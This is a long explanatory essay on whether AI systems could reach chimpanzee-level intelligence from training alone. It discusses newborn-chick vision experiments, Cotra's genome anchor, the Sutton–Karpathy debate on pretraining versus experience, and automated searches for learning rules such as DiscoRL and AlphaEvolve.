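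The researchers then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a virtual chick moving around in it. They used these to train vision transformers, which process images with the type of network behind most language models and have no built-in assumptions about how images are arranged in space. Training taught the networks to give similar descriptions to images less than about a third of a second apart, since views that close in time usually show the same thing. The networks could then tell the objects apart from new angles at least as well as the chicks, although the smallest network did worse than the others.

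The machines had one clear advantage over the chicks, which never got any labels: the researchers added a simple classifier to each trained network and trained it on labeled images of both objects. A version that used no labels still did better than chance.

The chicks and the networks had roughly comparable amounts of experience. Pandey and colleagues cite an estimate that a brain learns from about ten images per second. At that rate, a chick awake half the time would get about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in a week. The networks went through their 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) also finds that deep networks can learn to recognize an object from new angles under these conditions.

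Newborn chicks also notice shape, even if they have seen only one object, and some psychologists take this as evidence of inborn knowledge. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) found that untrained transformers group objects by color instead. After training on a virtual chick's views of a single rotating object, the transformers grouped new objects by shape. They did not learn to do this when the researchers restricted where the virtual chick could look or move. The ability to group objects by shape, which might otherwise pass for inborn knowledge, seems to have come from moving around.

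However, the standard training method in that work also randomly altered the colors of 80% of the images, which could train a network to rely less on color. Pandey and colleagues found that imitating how a retina transforms images could replace such alterations. A chick inherits its retina, so part of its evolved prior may be in its eyes.

Machines did much worse in another experiment. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, used data from chicks that had grown up with one object on one background. The chicks recognized the object on new backgrounds. The artificial agents moved around on their own in a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber. Their reward at each moment was the share of their view that the object filled. This simple drive was enough to make nearly all of them approach the object, much as an imprinted chick does.

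None of the agents could reliably recognize the object on a new background. Larger networks and ten times as much training didn't help, and neither did adding memory or a camera that responded only to changes in the image. Agents that used powerful vision models already trained on large collections of images failed too.

The object and the background always appeared together, so nothing in the agents' experience favored one over the other. Chicks favor the object. Garimella and colleagues think animals do this through an inborn tendency to treat things that move together as one object. Some of the pretrained vision models did separate the object from its background internally, but the agents didn't learn to rely on that information.

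More varied experience should also resolve the ambiguity. An agent that had earned reward near the same object on a thousand backgrounds would learn to ignore the background. An inborn preference for moving things may save a great deal of this experience. Under the experience-only reading of "training alone", an AI can make up for the missing preference if its developers give it enough variety, but it will need more experience than a chick.

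Nobody has run the same test on apes, because researchers can't raise newborn primates under such strict control. The nearest evidence comes from human infants. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that the brains of two-month-olds already respond differently to different categories of object. This ability may not be inborn, because at ten images per second for half of each day, a two-month-old has had about 26 million images to learn from.

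### The genome anchor

Cotra uses the length of the genome to estimate training costs. Evolution searched among genomes, which are short, rather than among all the possible ways to connect a large brain. Perhaps training also needs to find only as many parameters as a genome has bytes, or 7.5 × 10^8. Her genome anchor still assumes that the model performs 10^16 FLOP per second and has an effective horizon of about five years on average. If training needs one five-year trial for each parameter, the total is:

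10^16 FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 trials ≈ 10^33 FLOP

Cotra's fuller calculation, which allows for uncertainty in these numbers, has a median of about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. This is about 1/30,000 of her estimate for an ordinary network with a horizon of around a year, but 6 million times the compute used to train Grok 4.

A chimpanzee's genome is no shorter than ours, so only its smaller brain lowers the estimate, to about 10^33. If training methods really have become 700 times as efficient since 2020, the figure falls to a little over 10^30. That is still more than 1,000 times the unofficial estimate for Mythos.

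Taken literally, the genome anchor requires researchers to invent a very compact kind of model, in which each parameter controls millions of operations per time step rather than 1 to 100. Cotra doubts that they could do this without understanding how genes build a brain, and she isn't sure that gradient descent could search among such models. Shuvaev and colleagues have since shown that gradient descent can find compact codes for small networks, but each number in their codes for digit-recognition networks encoded only a few hundred to a thousand connections.

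Cotra finds another interpretation more plausible, in which developers would train an ordinary network and the genome's length would indicate only how much the network has to learn from long trials. The network could learn nearly everything else from quick feedback. This would fit an animal that inherits a few good drives and learning rules and learns the rest from moment to moment.

She then tests the idea on mice, whose genomes are about as long as ours, using her example of a model smaller than a mouse's brain that learns video games as quickly as a person. With one-hour trials, the genome anchor gives:

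10^11 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 trials = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

At Cotra's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this comes to $2.7 million, though she gives $2.25 million. She estimated that training the same model as an ordinary network would cost about $200 million. In 2020 no model could learn complex new games this way, despite attempts at meta-learning. Cotra wasn't surprised that nobody had spent $200 million, but $2.25 million was easily affordable, so she took the failure as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

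The evidence was never conclusive. The trials add up to about 86,000 years of play, less than AlphaStar's 400,000 years, but AlphaStar trained on only one game. A model would need a huge variety of games to learn how to learn, and the attempts before 2020 may have failed because they lacked that variety.

The test is also much less informative now that training runs have grown so much. Training Grok 4 took nearly 2,000 times as much computation as the genome anchor calls for in the mouse test, and about 25 times as much as the estimate for an ordinary network. Both estimates predict that a model trained with that much computation could learn new games as quickly as people, so a success wouldn't favor either one, and a failure would count against both if the developers had tried to train the ability. Only a success with around 3 × 10^23 FLOP and methods like those of 2020 would specifically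 support the genome anchor.

### Whether fast learners rely on stored knowledge

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast in 2025 that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing, hearing and moving, which their ancestors had to do for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn them from much less data than AI models need, and what they learn is more reliable. Sutskever concluded that humans probably have a better method of learning, not just more knowledge to start with.

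Dogs can learn to guide blind people or find drugs, and the chimpanzee Ayumu learned to touch numerals on a screen, though none of their ancestors did anything of the kind. Cotra takes this as a sign that evolution improved learning itself, by shaping the brain's layout, motivation and attention as well as the way its connections change.

A skill's newness doesn't prove that learners start without inborn help. Geometry may draw on an inborn sense of space, and a dog that herds sheep is probably adapting the way its ancestors hunted. If people do have a better learning method, as Sutskever argues, they presumably inherited it, so engineers would still have to replace that method. This might be easier than replacing a large store of knowledge, because a method could be short enough to write down once somebody found it, though Cotra doubted in 2020 that researchers would find it by hand.

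The abilities that Sutskever was willing to credit to evolution are a large part of chimpanzee intelligence. A robot might need far more practice than an ape to use a stick because it has a worse way of learning, or because the ape was born with a better grasp of bodies and objects. We can't determine which explanation is right from how quickly humans learn mathematics.

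## Human design and human text in place of an evolved starting point

An ape may inherit a better way of learning or a better grasp of bodies and objects. A machine needs an equivalent of whichever it is, and AI developers have two sources that evolution lacked. Engineers can design a learning method directly, and a machine can learn from trillions of words written by people, who already have an ape's abilities.

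### Engineers in evolution's place

In Byrnes's analogy, the program code corresponds to the genome and the training run to a lifetime, so engineers take the place of evolution. Byrnes defends this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* by arguing that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write. A program that recognizes trucks, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture a great deal of detail about how trucks look. Learning methods meet neither condition, because one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles are simple, such as the idea that something seen once will probably turn up again.

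History so far supports Byrnes's view. Engineers who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and tinkered with prototypes, rather than breeding airplanes over many generations. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Byrnes points out that people wrote every part of AlphaStar's complicated learning method, except perhaps the values of some adjustable settings.

Slow feedback is another reason to expect human design. Suppose each candidate for an apelike learner has to run for three months before developers can tell how well it learns. One machine could then test 40 candidates in ten years. If each test shows only whether the new candidate beats the last one, the search gains at most 40 bits, while a genome holds 6 × 10^9 bits. Developers could narrow this gap by testing many candidates at once or testing smaller ones. But an engineer who works out why a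 candidate failed learns much more than one bit from the failure.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) observed that AI methods based on search and learning had repeatedly overtaken methods based on human knowledge. The programmer known as geohot (2024), in *where the bitter lesson ends*, asks how far engineers should take this lesson. He wants a car that learns to drive as people do, so its code shouldn't include anything about traffic cones, since human DNA doesn't either. But evolution was also a search, so he asks why it is acceptable for engineers to write in by hand what DNA does contain.

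Byrnes's rule is reasonable for learning methods, which are simple and slow to test. It is less convincing for drives, which may be numerous and arbitrary. Byrnes expects engineers to ignore most of the brain's drives and put in their own rewards, starting with the obvious ones and adjusting them by trial and error. Those rewards might be enough for a machine that does what its owners ask, but a machine with an ape's general intelligence also needs some reason to pick up unfamiliar objects before anyone has given it a task.

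### What engineers have supplied and what is missing

Engineers have supplied several kinds of starting structure. They design the network's layout, called its architecture. A convolutional network, for example, easily learns patterns that look the same wherever they appear in an image. Engineers also choose the objective, such as predicting the next word, and the optimizer, which is the rule that changes the parameters. They select the training text and build the tasks for reinforcement learning.

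Karpathy tested such improvements on one small problem by rebuilding a network that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits and applying 33 years' worth of better methods. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that these methods halved the error, but that reducing it further took ten times as much data and much longer training.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) presents Sutton's plan for a new kind of agent and lists what he thinks engineers still have to provide. He says agents should learn continually, plan with models of the world, form high-level knowledge for themselves, and learn how to generalize. Continual learning is hard because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys much of what it knew. Sutton proposes giving every parameter its own step size, which the system also learns, so that parameters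 holding settled knowledge would change very little while others changed quickly. He would also keep adding new units with random connections, since a network loses its initial variety as it trains.

Generalization is a problem because many solutions can fit the same training data. Sutton told Patel that nothing in gradient descent favors a solution that also works in new situations, so researchers fiddle with the system until they get one. The artificial agents that couldn't recognize the chicks' object on a new background had failed to generalize in this way.

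Karpathy makes a similar list based on the parts of the brain. He compares the transformer to the cortex because the transformer can learn patterns in almost any kind of data. He sees no clear counterpart to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, or to the amygdala, which he associates with emotions and instincts. These comparisons are loose, and a machine may not need a copy of every part, but it does need lasting memory, so that it can remember next week how it opened a latch today.

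Byrnes thinks a generally intelligent machine will probably keep learning while it works, as people do. He also expects developers to use some automated search to adjust the settings of a human-designed learning method. He therefore accepts the reading of "training alone" that allows a small outer loop of this kind, though he doesn't think today's methods are good enough.

### Karpathy's case for starting from text

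The best-known argument for using human text is Karpathy's *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), which was prompted by Patel's 2025 interview with Sutton. Karpathy asks whether any single algorithm could learn everything from experience in the world. People often cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without seeing any human games, as proof that one could. But Karpathy considers Go a closed little world, essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe.

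Animals are the other supposed proof, and Karpathy doesn't accept that they start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does, it wouldn't get far. From there his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution gives an animal's brain a powerful starting point, and much of what looks like learning is maturing or fine-tuning.
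2. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution.
3. Their networks also have billions of parameters, which need a signal rich enough to set them.
4. Documents from the internet supply such a signal.
5. Pretraining on them therefore gives a network a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" and offers it as one solution to the cold start problem, which is that a system can't learn from rewards until it sometimes earns them. He ran into this problem at OpenAI while working on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random clicking earned too few rewards for the agent to learn anything. Developers now build such agents on top of language models.

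Some arithmetic supports step 3. Patel mentions a version of Llama 3, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, that learned from about 15 trillion word-pieces. Each word-piece is a right answer to compare with the model's prediction, so the training supplied more than 200 right answers per parameter. By contrast, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel estimates that a language model learns only about one bit per attempt when its reward depends on the final outcome. Collecting one bit per parameter this way would take 70 billion attempts, or about 130,000 years at a minute each. Running the attempts in parallel would take less time, but the model would still need the same total experience.

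The argument is weaker at step 4, because text isn't the only rich signal. Sutton's agent would learn from everything it senses, and reward would be a small part of its data. A robot that predicts its camera's next image can compare its prediction with every pixel of the actual image. Much of that detail is useless, whereas people have already picked out what matters to them when they write text. But step 3 shows only that a large network needs plenty of feedback, which experience can provide.

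Like Zador's colt, the zebra is also better evidence about one particular skill than about a chimpanzee's general intelligence.

Karpathy doubts that a machine could succeed on experience alone, but he accepts the reading of "training alone" that allows any data. He doesn't claim that such training would produce an ape. He calls today's language models ghosts, meaning imperfect replicas of what people have written. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, or might leave them as different from animals as airplanes are from birds.

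### Whether pretraining supplies knowledge or a way to learn

Patel objected that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than knowledge itself, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy partly agreed but replied that pretraining does both. To predict text well, a network also has to develop procedures for picking up new patterns without changing its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. For example, after training on many sets of points that each lie on a line, a network can take several points from a new line and work out the next value. Karpathy recalled research suggesting that it does this by running something like a small gradient descent internally.

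Pretraining may therefore perform some meta-learning by accident, which would bring it closer to what evolution did. But what the model learns in use doesn't last. By Patel's figures, the Llama model's parameters hold about 0.07 bits for each word-piece of training text. In use, the model holds 320 kilobytes for each word-piece in front of it, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what the parameters hold to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what the model holds in use to working memory. A chimpanzee learning to open a latch needs to learn as quickly as the model does in use, and to retain the skill as permanently as the parameters retain their training.

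Another difficulty, according to Byrnes, is that a learner that already knows a lot when it starts a task has less to gain from learning. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome can hold so little knowledge that animals have to acquire most of it themselves, but a language model has room to store the answers. Karpathy suspects that stored knowledge holds models back in unfamiliar situations, and he would like to remove much of it, leaving what he calls a cognitive core.

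Predicting text also takes less general ability than surviving in a dangerous world. Karpathy points out in *The space of minds* that an animal has to handle many different tasks, and failing at any of them can kill it. A language model that can't count the letters in a word faces no such penalty. Pretraining can therefore produce very uneven abilities, with nothing in the process to correct the weak ones.

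### Sutton's squirrel

Sutton thinks developers should look at what humans share with other animals. He argues that supervised learning needs examples of the right output, but an animal's output is the movement of its muscles, and nobody shows it how to move each one. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says this is true even in school. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but the child has to work out how to pronounce it. Khurram Javed, his former student, adds that anyone else who copied the movements of Sutton's mouth exactly would produce a different sound.

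Karpathy agrees that animals don't do supervised learning. The closest example he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide a spoon. Chimpanzees don't seem to rely much on copying either, since they rarely reproduced a demonstrated solution in the test battery.

According to Sutton, animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things out. Humans did the same long before they had language, so he thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He also credits squirrels with abstract thought, citing their skill at finding new ways into a bird feeder when people try to keep them out. In 2025 he called language "a small veneer" on the surface. In 2026 he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put the fluent use of language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence, which is more than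 "a small veneer" suggests, though neither description is a measurement.

Sutton also doubts that text gives a machine a useful starting point. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say, but a conversation doesn't tell it whether that was the right thing to say. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June 2026 that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate its own outputs, so it can't make real discoveries.

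Patel replies that a model can imitate first and be tested against reality afterwards. Developers used reinforcement learning to train language models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The models were rewarded for right answers, but they could earn those rewards only because pretraining had given them a reasonable start. Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but got civilization to the point where it could build solar panels. AlphaGo learned from human games first and still became better than any human. The human games weren't necessary in the long run, since its successor, AlphaZero, became better still without them.

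Sutton had already answered the mathematical example in his interview with Patel. He said that the rules of mathematics are known in advance, while an agent has to learn what its actions do in the physical world. This is a good answer for apes, because a proof checker can verify a model's steps in mathematics, but no similar set of rules covers a stick that has begun to bend.

A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two men had talked past each other because Patel was thinking of science and engineering and Sutton of infants. Infants are the more relevant model for a chimpanzee's intelligence, and a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of it.

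In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask accepts that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, but he thinks that by doing without it, Sutton is in effect proposing to rerun evolution and throw away everything that humans and nature have already learned. That isn't quite fair, because Sutton would have engineers write the learning method. Sutton also points out that only one machine would have to learn from scratch, since the others could start as copies. Even a very long artificial childhood might be worthwhile if it only had to happen once. But copying doesn't reduce the training the first machine needs, and if that takes trials on the scale of Cotra's longest horizons, nobody can afford it.

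The two sides are closer than the argument about squirrels suggests. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning can in principle work together, though in practice researchers tend to get attached to the knowledge. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that he mainly objects that the models don't learn afterwards. He would still train a new model from the beginning, so it could learn how to learn along with everything else.

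Sutton is the clearest supporter of the experience-only reading, but he doesn't think today's training would succeed under that reading. He calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient". In July 2026 The Decoder reported that he and Javed had founded Oak Lab to develop an alternative. They want to eventually run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, and have it learn and plan as it runs.

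### What people leave out when they write

People can see, walk and handle objects long before they can write. Their texts record what they noticed or concluded using those abilities, and can still convey much of what an ape knows. A model can learn from text which things are edible, what tools are for, and that a rival who didn't see food being hidden won't know where it is. Stories contain many examples of people acting on what they know, want or wrongly believe. A model can also learn general habits from text, such as checking whether the evidence for a choice was sound.

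People rarely write down facts that everyone knows, such as that a stick won't pass through a solid wall. A model may still infer such facts from many small hints, since people write about broken windows, locked doors and keys dropped behind sofas. More text, or text written to teach these facts, should leave the model with fewer gaps.

Other things go unwritten because nobody can put them into words. For example, nobody can write down exactly how hard a particular hand should grip a particular wet stick. Javed describes people who lose the inner sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, although they presumably know as much about walking as they ever did. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. At first they lack a working connection between what they sense and how they move, and more text wouldn't supply it.

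### What video and recorded actions add

Text, video and action data train a model to make different predictions:

words so far → next word

images so far → next image

sensations so far + own action → next sensation

Video supplies much of what writers leave out, including shapes, distances and the way things fall. But it doesn't show forces, so a hand holding an egg can look much like a hand holding a stone. A passive viewer may also mistake correlation for causation. Open umbrellas and rain appear together in many videos, but a learner that can open an umbrella itself will soon find that doing so doesn't make it rain.

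For a few of an ape's abilities, these sources could in principle provide the following:

| Ability | Text | Video | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following food under moving cups | The rules of the game | The movements and where the food turns up | Little more |
| Choosing a long enough stick | The fact that it has to reach | Lengths and distances | Attempts that reached or fell short |
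| Pushing a stick through a barrier | The plan | The visible movement | Forces and motor commands |
| Knowing what a rival has seen | Many examples in stories | Where others look and what they do next | How others respond to the learner |
| Recovering when the stick slips | The advice to try again | Other bodies recovering | Corrections that worked for one body |

One way to record actions is to have a person steer a robot. The operator's skill shapes every movement, so the recording captures some of the animal competence that writers take for granted. Training on such recordings is a kind of supervised learning that Sutton and Karpathy agree animals never get, but a machine may still benefit from it, just as airplanes benefit from engines that birds don't have.

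However, somebody has to make such recordings, whereas the internet's text already exists. The recordings cover only the situations that people chose to record, and a movement that works for one robot may fail for another with longer arms or worn joints, much as Sutton's mouth movements would fail for Javed. Learning from recorded human actions also doesn't count as "training alone" if that means learning only from experience, because a person has already worked out what to do.

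A simulator lets a machine produce its own experience easily. When Javed's interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving car companies do much of their training in simulators, he replied that large teams of engineers have to build the simulators and correct them whenever they differ from the real world. He proposed that the agent learn its own simulator from experience and keep correcting it. His example is a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. Without experts who already understand the problem, nobody would know what artificial data to give the drone, but it could send out a sound, move, and learn from the echo.

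## Automated search over learning rules, architectures and environments

If neither engineers nor human text can supply everything that a chimpanzee inherits, developers could search for the missing part automatically, by rerunning a piece of evolution on computers. The search would repeat five steps:

1. Propose a set of candidate learners with different network layouts, learning rules, drives or starting parameters.
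2. Train each candidate through something like a lifetime.
3. Score each one on how well it learns unfamiliar tasks.
4. Keep the best.
5. Copy the survivors with small changes, and return to step 2.

### How many lifetimes a developer can afford

The cost of the search is:

total FLOP = candidates per generation × generations × FLOP per lifetime

A chimpanzee's brain performs about 10^23 FLOP while it grows up. 10^27 FLOP, roughly the unofficial estimate for Mythos, is therefore enough for 10^4 lifetimes, or 100 candidates in each of 100 generations. A hundred generations of wild chimpanzees take only a few thousand years, in which evolution changes very little. If artificial learners need a thousand times as much computation as a chimpanzee, as Cotra assumed, the same 10^27 FLOP is enough for ten lifetimes.

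Testing many candidates at once also adds little information. Picking the best of 100 candidates supplies at most log2(100) bits, or about 6.6. A hundred generations therefore supply at most about 660 bits, a tiny fraction of what a genome holds.

### Getting more out of the budget

Developers can test small models in place of full-sized ones. If a small model's lifetime takes a thousandth of the computation, 10^27 FLOP is enough for ten million lifetimes. But the learning rule that works best in a small network may not work best in a large one.

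Stopping poor candidates early saves more compute. Suppose developers train 1,000 candidates for 1% of a lifetime, the best 100 for 10%, and the best ten for a whole lifetime. Each stage uses as much compute as ten full lifetimes, so the search tests 1,000 candidates with the compute of 30 full lifetimes. By combining this with the small models, developers could test over 300 million candidates with 10^27 FLOP. That is still far fewer than evolution tests, with 10^19 insects alive today.

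But early stopping favors learners that improve quickly at first, and apes start slowly. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested an automatically discovered learning rule on Acrobot, a task in which an agent must build up momentum to reach its goal. After 500,000 steps the agents still failed almost every time, so a search that stopped training there would have discarded the rule. After 4 million steps, four of the five agents had learned to reach the goal.

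Replacing selection with gradients may save the most computation. Suppose a learning rule has a million adjustable numbers. With selection, the developers learn only which version of the rule did best. If they can use calculus to trace a learner's final score back through its training, a single lifetime shows them how a small change to each number would affect the score, so they can improve all million at once. But the computer then has to store or recompute the steps of the learner's training, which gets harder as lifetimes get longer.

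Developers can also start from a method people have already designed and search only for improvements to it. This makes good candidates much more common, but the search may never find methods very different from those people already know.

### Starting late and passing through known stages

*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) compares four starting points for developing machine intelligence. In emergent evolution, developers program only a simple artificial physics or chemistry and wait for self-replicators to emerge. A meta-evolutionary algorithm starts with creatures that can already reproduce, but lets the rules for mutation, development and selection evolve too. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm fixes those rules and varies only the genomes, and ordinary machine learning doesn't use evolution at all.

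Starting a simulation of evolution earlier requires fewer assumptions that could be wrong, but it wastes more computation on uninteresting behavior. To find a compromise, for each point in Earth's history Hannun adds the complexity of the most advanced organism to the time still needed to evolve human intelligence. The total is lowest around the appearance of large multicellular organisms, about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed. Hannun suspects that meta-evolutionary algorithms offer the best trade-off.

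The calculation is only suggestive, because Hannun judged the complexity by eye and the answer depends on how much complexity counts as equal to a billion years. Starting there would also save none of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor, which counts only from the first neurons onward. To avoid most of that computation, developers would have to start with something that already works like a brain, and today's neural networks may be close enough.

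In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues propose taking a system through evolution's main stages in order. They illustrate the benefit with a search for the one sequence of 20 left-or-right choices that leads to a goal. Trying every sequence takes up to 2^20 attempts, about a million. Four waypoints would divide the route into five stretches of four choices. Each stretch has 2^4, or 16, possibilities, so the whole search takes at most 5 × 16 = 80 attempts.

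Searching in stages works only if the search can detect when it has reached a stage, and if that stage leads toward ape-level intelligence. Evolutionary history helps with the second condition, because the ancestors of apes did pass through a series of simpler abilities. The proposed stages begin with movement and basic sensing, continue through chasing, escaping and cooperating, and end with tool use. But this history is evidence only of what those ancestors could do, not of which network parameters would lead to ape-level intelligence. Two robots may walk equally well even though only one has a network that can easily learn to use tools.

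Mineault and colleagues would also use gradient descent instead of random mutation and let each generation inherit what the last one learned, so that developers would have to run most of the training that corresponds to childhood only once.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The AI researcher Jeff Clune has proposed the most ambitious plan for automated search. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes an AI-generating algorithm, which would produce general AI with as little human design as possible. Clune bases his case partly on computer vision, where networks that learned the whole task overtook hand-written feature detectors from about 2012. He expects automated search to overtake the hand design of learning systems in the same way. The alternative, as he sees it, is for people to discover dozens or hundreds of components and then work out how to fit them together.

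His plan rests on what he calls three pillars:

- searching for network architectures
- searching for learning algorithms, a form of meta-learning
- generating environments for the learners to learn in

Clune considers the environments the hardest part and the least studied. A search needs some signal from the start, so developers can't simply generate tasks that reward intelligence. He borrows the example of trying to evolve human intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria, which would all score zero. A score can also lead a search into a dead end. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because the technology came from radar.

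Clune and his colleagues built POET, a program that trains simulated walking robots on obstacle courses. It begins with one easy course and one controller, the network that moves the robot. When the controller does well enough, POET copies the course with a small change, such as a wider gap, and starts training a copy of the controller on it. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing controllers. POET can also move a controller to another course, where it often does much better than a controller that had stopped improving there.

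POET generated a growing set of obstacle courses together with robots that could handle them, at least to some degree. But the courses had only rough ground, gaps and tree stumps, so a robot couldn't learn to open a door from any of them. Clune wants environments that are much more varied but still related, so that what a learner picks up in one helps it in the next.

Clune acknowledged that the manual route might need only a few components. Language models have since improved greatly using one main type of network and the simple objective of predicting text. This weakens his argument based on the long list of components, at least for abilities that can be learned from text.

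### Learning rules found by machines

Early searches mostly rediscovered known methods. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, evolved machine-learning programs from basic mathematical operations and arrived at two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, a decades-old technique.

In the same year, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a search to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The resulting rule had its own substitute for the value function, the standard estimate of future reward. They discovered the rule entirely in toy environments, but agents that used it also made some progress on Atari video games.

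In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues published a much larger version, called DiscoRL, in Nature. Its learning rule is itself a neural network. The rule takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets. Training then moves the outputs of the agent's network toward those targets. At first the rule's parameters are random, so agents trained with it learn nothing useful.

The researchers ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment but all using the same learning rule. They measured how well the agents did after learning, calculated how to change the rule so that agents would do better, and repeated this many times. They then froze the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked well in environments that looked very different and required different actions. It also worked in agents with far more parameters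 than those used to discover it, which suggests that researchers might save computation by testing rules on small models.

A later rule, Disco103, was discovered using 103 environments. Gaspard reports that this took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each core can perform about 6 × 10^13 operations per second, so the total was less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the computation in a chimpanzee's childhood.

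By Gaspard's figures, the search on 57 Atari games found its best learning rule after about 34 billion steps of play. Each agent lived for between 20 million and 200 million steps, so the search took roughly 170 to 1,700 lifetimes. 10,000 lifetimes therefore don't seem obviously too few when gradients guide the search.

Agents trained with the discovered rules still don't learn like apes. They learn slowly, even in Atari games, which are much simpler environments than a forest. In Gaspard's tests, new agents using Disco103 averaged 327 points on Q*bert after 500,000 steps and 874 after 4 million, which is about three days of nonstop play at 15 decisions per second.

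Gaspard also tried to discover a learning rule without any human-designed games. Random neural networks served as the games and determined what happened after each action and how much reward it earned. Gaspard chose 16 in which a standard algorithm could learn to do better than simple patterns of action. The search used about 616 GPU hours and, judging by the agents' average lifespan, around 700 short lifetimes.

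The new rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games but lost on most of them to DQN, an algorithm that people had designed by 2015. In a simulated moon landing, agents averaged −185 points with the untrained rule, 47 with the new one, 94 with Disco103 and 188 with DQN. These tests used far smaller agents than DiscoRL's and gave them simple lists of numbers instead of images, so the results may understate what Disco103 can do. Even so, they show that training in random worlds can improve a learning rule, and that a discovered rule doesn't always beat one designed by people.

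It is also unclear how well these rules would work around other learning agents, which a young chimpanzee has to deal with every day. Disco103 came from single-agent environments, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the question of what happens when an agent using it has a teammate that is also learning.

Researchers don't yet know which kind of outer loop works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had barely compared the methods.

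### Programs that evolve with help from a language model

Another kind of search evolves ordinary computer code. The best-known example is *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which keeps a population of programs and uses language models to propose changes to them. It runs and scores the new programs, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes. The language models don't train on the problem during the search (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026). A human programmer has to supply instructions, a starting program and scoring code, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

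Google DeepMind (2025) describes a case in which AlphaEvolve started with a bare outline of a program and designed much of a new optimization procedure over 15 mutations. The procedure found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to search for learning methods. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that it found new ones for games in which players can't see everything, and that they outperformed the best existing methods.

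A language model makes this kind of search much more efficient than natural evolution because it proposes changes that a programmer might sensibly try, whereas most random mutations to a program would break it. But the model's proposals are based on human text, so a search like this would not count as success from experience alone, even if the learner it produced was never trained on text.

These searches can also invent less than they appear to. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each lasting 100 rounds, on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The searches most often adjusted numbers in the program. Changes to a program's basic structure were more likely than other changes to improve the score, but the searches made them less often. In a typical run, about 30%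 of the added lines of code were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of some of the mathematical runs and tuned the numbers in them with a standard method, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the best program from the whole run, which suggests that much of the later searching was inefficient tuning. Tuning may be enough if developers already have nearly the right learner, but an ape's way of learning may require a structure that nobody has thought of.

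### Whether the answers were already in the search

Byrnes made a similar objection years before DiscoRL, when some people took a 2021 search by John Co-Reyes and colleagues as proof that a search can invent a fundamental learning method. The search had arrived at temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects each prediction by comparing it with a slightly later one. Byrnes replied that the researchers already knew the method was good and had deliberately made sure their search could express it. By his count, the search supplied at most 104 bits, while people wrote the surrounding code, which was probably thousands of lines long.

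He accepts that researchers might need only a few more such searches to reach human-level AI, though he doubts it. But he rules out a slow outer loop that designs a learner from nothing, on principles its developers don't understand, because such a loop can't gather enough information.

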